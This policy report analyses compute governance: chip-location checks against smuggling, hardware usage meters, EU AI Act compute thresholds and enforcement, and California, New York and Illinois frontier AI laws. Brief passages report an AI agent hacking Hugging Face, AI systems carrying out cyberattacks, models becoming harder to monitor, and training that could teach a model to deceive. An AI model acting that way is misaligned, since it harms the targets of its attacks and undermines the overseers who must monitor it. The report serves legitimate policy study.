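An easier trick is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A training cluster can read its data from disks on site, so it could run for months without answering a ping. The authority couldn't tell from the missing responses whether the chip was in use, broken or sitting in storage as a spare. The March text required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June text says the rule "may" include that duty. Without it, a smuggler could defeat the check by leaving pings unanswered.

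A chip can stay in its licensed location and still serve the wrong customer. If a Chinese developer rents it over the internet, the chip passes every location check, and BIS has to rely on its November rule and the cloud company's records.

### How many chips go missing

Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate that Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET. If the chips were as fast as an H100 on average, their combined computing power would be a little under half of what is planned for Abilene. Connected in a single network, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. But smugglers deliver to many buyers, so no Chinese developer is likely to have all of the chips in one place.

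The estimate is quite uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise explains that the total depends heavily on how much of the smuggling is hidden. If half is hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

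### What CSET recommends

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, examines five ways of locating a chip: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from the surrounding network. The report judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections meet all four criteria.

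The report compares the costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and counting how many diverted chips each method would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Inspectors have to travel to each site repeatedly, whereas a server can ping one more chip at little extra cost. The report calls the total cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends using pings to find suspicious chips and inspectors to follow them up.

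According to CSET, location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them, but nobody knows how much smuggling this would deter. The report also says that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

Its design advice differs from the bill in two ways. First, it recommends that one organization (which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) know where each chip should be and report when it is somewhere else, however many times the chip changes hands. That would close the gap the bill leaves between successive owners. Second, it sets a higher standard of proof. An attestation depends mostly on a company's own records, much like the inventory software that CSET found insecure. The bill reduces this weakness by requiring the American company to keep continuous control of the chips, a requirement that should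 work for a large cloud company but would be hard for a reseller to meet.

### Untested, or doable?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chip companies, objects that the bill would mandate untested mechanisms. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who backs the bill, says Nvidia privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review article summarized by Newsroom America.

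Both may be right. An engineer can know that pings work on a cooperative customer's servers without knowing how well they work against a smuggler with millions of dollars at stake. CSET gives the industry some support, because it recommends a testing period in which companies use whatever method they prefer before BIS settles on one. The bill leaves some room for this, since Commerce could accept several mechanisms at first and has two years before its report on stronger ones. The objection is a good reason not to write one method into law, but it is a weaker reason to vote against this bill, which doesn't do that.

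Nvidia itself has since weakened the objection. On November 30, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the software is free and quotes Nvidia describing the aim as combating "possible smuggling and diversion". According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and combines data from the servers with signal delays. A new compliance chief will report to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to its board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement will start.

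Three days later, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Fleet Intelligence may help find these computers, especially if Nvidia compares the chips it has shipped with the chips that appear online. But Nvidia would be checking its own customers, and each diverted chip it found would embarrass the company and might lose it a buyer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid this conflict of interest.

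### Could a chip report what it computes?

A location check would help to enforce export controls, but would do almost nothing to show that a developer has begun a large training run. For that, the authority needs to know how a chip is being used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by how close engineers are to making them work. Five of them concern monitoring:

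| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Number and type of chips, hours used | Available now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a cluster is probably training a model | Available now if the operator cooperates; more work needed if it tries to hide |
| Power meters | That a large cluster is running | Available now, but imprecise |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting, and the stated purpose | Near-term, because providers would have to coordinate |
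| A meter inside the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research and development |

The first four don't need new chips, but they are weakest where the developer owns the data center.

Power use is hard to falsify but reveals little about what a cluster is computing. A cluster simulating the climate can draw as much electricity as one training a model, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would give false alarms. Small training runs are also hard to detect in a site's total power use. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, less than 1% of the power of a 20-megawatt site.

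An H100 already has counters that record its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. But engineers added them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against an owner who cheats. It might still suit domestic regulation of companies that mostly want to comply.

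Two other designs would be harder to cheat. One scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and cuts off essential functions when the allowance runs out. A block would use up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and data transfer. This processor would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

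Neither design exists as a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take about four more years to spread widely. If the companies started at the end of 2026, regulators could start relying on the hardware between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Even a perfect meter would only count a chip's operations. If 100,000 H100s share a training run of 10^26 operations, each performs 10^21 over about a month. A chip used to answer users' questions for that month can show the same count. To recognize a single training run, someone would have to combine the readings from all the chips with records of the traffic between them. They would then know roughly how much compute went into the model, but not what it can do.

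The Chip Security Act's requirements are about diversion and don't include a workload meter. The June text directs Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" when it considers stronger mechanisms, so research on meters might fit there. But Commerce would have to give priority to protecting confidentiality, which fits poorly with a device that monitors customers' work.

### Chips already in the racks

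Commerce's requirements would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip installed before the rule takes effect could stay in place without a security mechanism. G42's first approved chips for Abu Dhabi, for example, will probably be running well before December 2027.

Software can reduce this gap, because pings don't require new hardware on chips that can already protect a secret key. Nvidia could add them to many installed chips through an update, as long as the owner installs it. The June text also lets Commerce verify the location of chips that have already left the country and keep a record of their users. Rehman would make that record compulsory. Export law counts a change of user within a country as a transfer, so handing G42's chips to a new operator could bring those chips under the rule even if they never leave the building.

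None of this works for a meter that has to be built into the chip. Nobody can add transistors to an installed H100, so regulators would have to wait for owners to install new chips. The wait depends on how fast owners replace chips and expand their fleets. The table compares two simplified cases: a fleet of constant size whose owner replaces a fifth of the chips each year, and a fleet that doubles every year while its owner retires nothing.

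| Years after metered chips go on sale | Metered share, constant fleet | Metered share, doubling fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 100% | 97% |

A new rule covers most chips sooner when the fleet grows quickly, but in the second case every old chip is still running after five years. If the fleet began with a million chips, a developer wanting to avoid the meters would still have a million to choose from. Owners might keep old chips longer because they have no meter, and those chips could sell for more secondhand.

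Chips that still work in 2034 will be as capable of passing a fixed compute threshold as they are now. They will be less useful for the largest training runs, though, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity.

The delay also affects unbuilt data centers. Anthropic has ordered capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, and most of it will probably open with unmetered chips even if the industry begins developing metering now. A rule on new chips could still take effect whenever a data center replaces its chips. Oracle's fifteen-year lease at Abilene is likely to outlast two or three sets of chips, so such a rule could take effect there several times after the county approved the site. The Chip Security Act would not apply to those replacements, because its requirements do not cover chips in the United States.

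## The EU AI Act: duties that begin with a training run

A meter inside a chip could at best show how much computation a developer has done. The European Union uses much the same number to decide which developers must test their models. Its AI Act, a 2024 law covering all 27 member countries, puts duties on the company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company's chips are. If OpenAI plans a large enough training run at Abilene for a model it will sell in Paris, it must tell the European Commission, the Union's executive, within two weeks of knowing how large the run will be.

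The Act calls such a company a "provider", which has nothing to do with the compute providers that rent out chips.

### Two ways to be a systemic risk

The Act has a lower and an upper tier of duties for models. The lower tier covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because academics and other non-commercial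 groups had built the smaller models in its sample.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training, so the law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, keeps that number but requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

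The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of weights, the size of the training data, test results, and how many businesses and people use the model. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the Act, also mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

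A developer that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model can argue that the model is an exception. If training hasn't finished, it may submit forecast test scores, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as grounds for an exception. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny of its safeguards by claiming that they work.

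The upper-tier duties apply from the start to a model above the threshold, but to one below it only once the Commission has learned enough to designate it. The model may have been on sale for months by then.

### Estimating compute before the run

The guidelines date a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives it general abilities. Developers reserve chips well before that, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. It accepts two main methods:

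- **From the hardware:** the same sum as for Abilene, based on the chips' number, speed and running time.
- **From the model:** 6 × number of weights × number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains.

The 6 in the second formula is a rule of thumb for large language models of a common design. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

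Suppose a developer plans to use 4,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of their top speed. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run will take roughly 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model has 100 billion weights and will train on 14 trillion tokens, the second formula gives a similar figure of 8.4 × 10^24. The developer must also add the 10^24 FLOP it spent generating private practice problems for the model, which brings the total to 9.3 × 10^24. It doesn't have to notify anyone yet, but it has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute use.

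On day 42 the developer decides to train for ten extra days, which raises the expected total to 1.07 × 10^25. The two-week deadline starts from that decision, so the notice is due by day 56, about nine days before the run passes the threshold. The notice must give the total to two significant figures (1.1 × 10^25) and explain the estimate. The guidelines do not require the developer to report where the machines are or who owns them.

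They also allow an error of 30% either way, so the developer's first estimate of 9.3 × 10^24 could have been honest and acceptable even if the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions:

| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
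| Generating private training data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating data that is publicly available |
| Earlier training of any weights the developer merges in or starts from | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

Leaving out safety tests is right, because counting them would penalize a developer for testing. The exception for distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another, is more troubling. A developer could train a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then use 4 × 10^24 to train a small student that learns many of the teacher's skills. The student would fall below the threshold if only its own compute were counted. The guidelines are not entirely clear on this case, because they also treat a company's later development of a model as part of the same model, and mention distillation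 as one reason that models are hard to tell apart.

The count treats all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^25 operations sooner even if the resulting model were no better.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt a model that somebody else trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If a developer trained an open-weight model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company would become a provider by using more than 10^25 FLOP to modify it. That much compute would take 1,000 H100s 290 days at 40% of their top speed. The company would then have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk.

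If the second company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24. The company would reach that in 96 days. Not knowing the figure makes the rule three times stricter in this example, which gives companies that adapt models a reason to ask for it.

The Commission admits that few modifications are this large today, and the dangerous ones may be much smaller. Someone with a single server of eight H100s could spend a day retraining an open model to stop refusing harmful requests. That would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, so the person would not become a provider under the one-third test. The Commission justifies its rule by saying that an original developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the developer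 should consider small ones in its own risk assessment. But the developer can do little about them once the weights are public.

Control of the weights can also affect who counts as having modified a model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's website and never receives the weights, the Commission may decide that OpenAI made the modification.

### What the developer must do

Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

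- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it or try to misuse it;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

The risk work must continue throughout the model's life, including during training. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies in another way and can expect more questions.

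The fourth duty affects the data center, because OpenAI could not secure its weights at Abilene by itself. It would have to demand guards, access controls and incident reports from Oracle, which would demand some of them from Crusoe. These requirements would pass from the developer down to the landlord, whereas the clauses in a federal lease would pass from the landlord up to the developer. A customer spending billions of dollars is well placed to insist on them. OpenAI's duties still apply if it moves its training elsewhere, and Microsoft has its own if it trains a large model in the Abilene space.

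The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release. A developer notifies the Commission, tests the model itself and may then release it. For a training run at Abilene, the Commission would receive the notice before the model existed but years after investors had paid for the campus, so the notice could affect the model's safeguards but not whether the campus was built.

The Act applies less clearly to a model that stays inside the company. It defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the European market. The guidelines extend this to internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. An American developer that used a new model only for its own research in Texas could argue that it met neither condition. It might still have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell the model later, but a company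 can put off that decision. A stolen or uncontrollable model would be dangerous even before it was sold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year, but since August 2, 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require safeguards. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could owe up to €1.5 billion.

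The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not postpone the rules on models. It also widened the AI Office's role in supervising products that a company builds on its own group's models, and removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to every developer by formally approving it.

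On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). An OpenAI agent had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and other incidents followed. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

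By October the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their systems (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

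Uuk describes an open letter urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that the Commission had done little beyond asking questions by late November. The letter also objects that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, including those about their compute. The Commission has no cluster reports to check these declarations against. Cloud companies' billing records could help, but not when a developer trains on its own machines.

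The evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030. The effectiveness of the powers also depends on how a company releases its model. OpenAI can switch off European access to a model on its own servers, but a recall cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

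### Is compute a good filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that developers can calculate the amount before training. Large runs are also expensive, so a threshold exempts most small companies and universities. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP on H100s would cost about $14 million. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. The choice of safeguards should then depend on tests of the finished model.

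Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, replies in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too loose and changes too fast. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within about a year because of better data and training methods. By the Commission's second formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

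Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model after training by letting it reason longer about each question or giving it tools, which adds little to the total training compute. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements.

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but it keeps the threshold because it needs a number that developers can calculate easily. Before a training run starts, developers can only forecast the alternatives, such as test scores and the number of users.

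Defenders of the threshold can also answer the Falcon example by pointing out that a new ability usually appears first in one of the largest models of its day, where the threshold triggers testing. Regulators then know the ability is possible by the time a small model has it. This helps, but it doesn't make the small model safe, and the authorities may have only a year or so to prepare. Designation is supposed to cover such models, but with 36 people the AI Office will probably notice some of them late.

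The AI Act burdens developers of harmless models that cross the threshold more than Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter suggests. Besides sending a notice, a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on all four duties at once and keeps them until the Commission accepts its objections. A fixed threshold also covers more companies each year as training runs grow.

Hooker suggests thresholds that change as the field advances, for example by covering the top few percent of models, along with an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A relative threshold would stay useful longer than a fixed one. But a developer can calculate FLOP from its own plans before training, while it can't know how its model will rank against competitors' unannounced ones. The Union could keep a fixed number for the first notice and use a relative measure, together with test results, to decide who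 has the heavier duties.

### Buildings under a separate policy

European policy on data centers mostly aims to get more of them built. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the Commission said that its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would aim to at least triple the Union's data center capacity in five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits for projects that meet standards on resource efficiency and innovation. The conditions described in the plan did not include testing models or notifying anyone of a training run.

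The same plan included up to five "AI gigafactories", publicly supported sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, backed by a €20 billion fund. By June 2025, companies and governments had offered 60 possible sites in 16 countries. If the chips were only as fast as H100s, such a site could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so the Union is helping to pay for sites where developers will routinely train models subject to its strictest rules. But the AI Act places the safety duties on whoever develops the model, not on the site operator that receives the money.

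Existing European law also requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a common database. The rule covers sites with only a few hundred H100s, far below any threshold in Biden's order. If the Union added the chips' combined speed and the main customers to these efficiency reports, the AI Office would have a register of European clusters to compare with developers' notices. The register would not cover Abilene or any other campus outside the Union.

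The grant agreement for a publicly funded gigafactory could go further than the AI Act by requiring every customer to notify the AI Office before a large run and let testers examine the result, even if the customer never planned to sell the model. Private customers might rent elsewhere to avoid such terms, as bidders for American federal land might have done. But most of them would already have similar duties if they sold their models in Europe, so the condition would add little. It would matter most for a developer that wanted to train a model on subsidized machines and keep it to itself.

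## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: duties on the developer

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act, so several states have written their own. California tried first, with a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have put safety duties on the developers of large models and fewer duties on the companies that run computing clusters. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that put the safety duties on developers alone, so a company that owns a data center but trains no models has no duties under them.

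### Two sets of duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. On H100s at $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so any larger run would have met both tests. If rental prices halved, the same run would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill. The cost test would have raised the amount of computing needed for coverage as prices fell. A state agency would also have revised the FLOP figure every year from 2027.

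The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

- **Before training:** protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. The plan had to include tests for "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.
- **Before release, or any use beyond training and testing:** assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep the test results, and add safeguards.
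- **Every year:** hire an outside auditor.
- **After a safety incident:** tell the attorney general within 72 hours.

A developer could not release or use a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. None of the later state laws has a ban like this.

The second set of duties fell on anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, the speed in Biden's 2023 order. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to:

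- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for;
- assess whether it planned to train a covered model;
- log the internet addresses from which it used the machines;
- keep the records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

An analysis by the California State Assembly called these "know your customer" requirements. They resembled the scheme Egan and Heim had proposed a year earlier, except that the operator did not have to report suspicious customers on its own initiative.

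The operator had to repeat the checks each time a customer used that much computing power. This requirement would have worked poorly at Abilene, where OpenAI could pass the threshold more than a hundred times a year without signing a new contract.

The bill also didn't specify when an operator should shut down a customer. It required developers, but not cluster operators, to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, even though operators would know less than developers about who depended on the model.

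The penalties show that the drafters cared more about the developer's duties than the cluster operator's. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a $140 million training run, that is up to $14 million or $42 million. A cluster operator would risk at most $50,000 for a first violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a $140 million customer.

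### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that focusing on the largest models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his objection that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* quotes his complaint that it would instead have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

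Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that companies building a powerful technology would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

Newsom's objection about small models was reasonable, and Hooker had made a similar one about compute thresholds in general. But exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and leaves small models just as free. SB 53 requires much less of developers, and that is probably a bigger reason he signed it than any change in which models it covers.

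### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

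California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a different bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that this version had a $100 million cost test like SB 1047's. In March 2026 Hochul signed a rewrite that closely follows California's law. The final text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

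Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
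| Trigger for the main duties | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on cluster operators | Yes | No | No | No |
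| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of computing cost for a first harmful violation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The central duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company must explain in the framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The state doesn't set a minimum standard for any of this, so the attorney general can enforce mostly what the company itself has promised. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

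A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new frontier model. It can do this on the day of release, whereas SB 1047 would have required a safety plan before training began.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. The auditor can read unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid a fee that depends on its findings. It checks whether the developer complied with its framework and reporting duties. It could find that a company skipped a promised test for biological weapons, but it would not have to judge whether the test was any good.

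The laws define a reportable incident narrowly. If a thief copied OpenAI's weights from the machines at Abilene, OpenAI would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report as soon as the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, when officials could still try to prevent that harm.

The penalties are also low for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The European Commission could fine a company with €500 million in revenue up to €15 million, or 3%.

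### What happened to the cluster duties

None of the three laws kept SB 1047's duties on cluster operators, which included customer checks. The only cluster in SB 53 is CalCompute, a proposed public cloud for researchers. The findings at the start of that law cover developers, whistleblowers and smaller companies but give no reason for dropping the customer checks.

The states therefore rely on developers to say when they have passed 10^26 FLOP. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 2027 and to consider whether anyone else can verify whether a developer meets them. A cloud company's billing records would be an obvious way to check, and SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to records about the same customers.

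New York could collect some of this information. Large frontier developers there must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement doesn't have to list data centers. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have power to write rules. The RAISE Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably ask developers where they train their models.

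Two of the laws also limit local regulation. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A California county can still reject a data center because of its water use, but it probably cannot require the tenant to test its models as a condition of approval.

### The case for regulating companies

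Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law should cover the large companies at the frontier rather than particular models or uses. Their sample trigger is $1 billion in spending on general-purpose AI research and development, in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They also discuss triggers based only on compute spending, and triggers that combine a company's spending with the size of a model it has trained. The three states' laws combine model size with company revenue instead of spending.

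One of their reasons is that it is hard to say what counts as a new model, because developers keep retraining models, combining them and giving them new tools. A law aimed at the company can instead require it to report every few months on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models, a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has some. The pair would be dangerous even though each model might look acceptable by itself.

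They reject a third option, making a dangerous ability itself the trigger. A developer would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

In his veto message, Newsom leaned toward regulating uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of that approach is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required businesses to assess AI systems that affected decisions such as hiring. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to get a chatbot's help with a job advertisement. The employer would also have no way to detect a model that had learned during training to deceive people. Rules on uses still make sense for harms that depend on the setting, such as an unfair loan decision, but a lender cannot do much about a model's ability to help design a weapon.

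The paper compares AI with finance and insurance. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after it goes on sale. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so many of the rules apply to the bank as a whole. A developer that serves a model from its own machines resembles a bank because it can change the model or its safeguards at any time, but a developer that publishes the model's weights gives up that control and is closer to a drug company.

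New York has put the department that supervises banks and insurers in charge of its AI law. Bank supervisors collect reports, but they also examine a bank's books and can close the bank. New York has not given the department similar powers over AI developers.

The three state laws base their duties only partly on the company, since even a large developer's framework and public reports cover only its models above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. The periodic reports they propose would cover such a model.

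### A startup with little revenue

Suppose a startup raises $2 billion, has no revenue, and spends $280 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. Under the three laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor. State attorneys general cannot fine it for ignoring those duties, because the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

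The revenue threshold also takes effect slowly. If the startup's revenue passes $500 million in March 2027, it will become a large developer in January 2028. Illinois will then give it another 90 days to hire an auditor. It could train several more models in the meantime.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would work better here, but only if the startup spends enough. It would cover the startup at $1.2 billion a year, including staff and experiments, but not at $600 million. Because planned spending counts, the duties could begin before the first training run, perhaps around the time the startup signs a lease for its chips.

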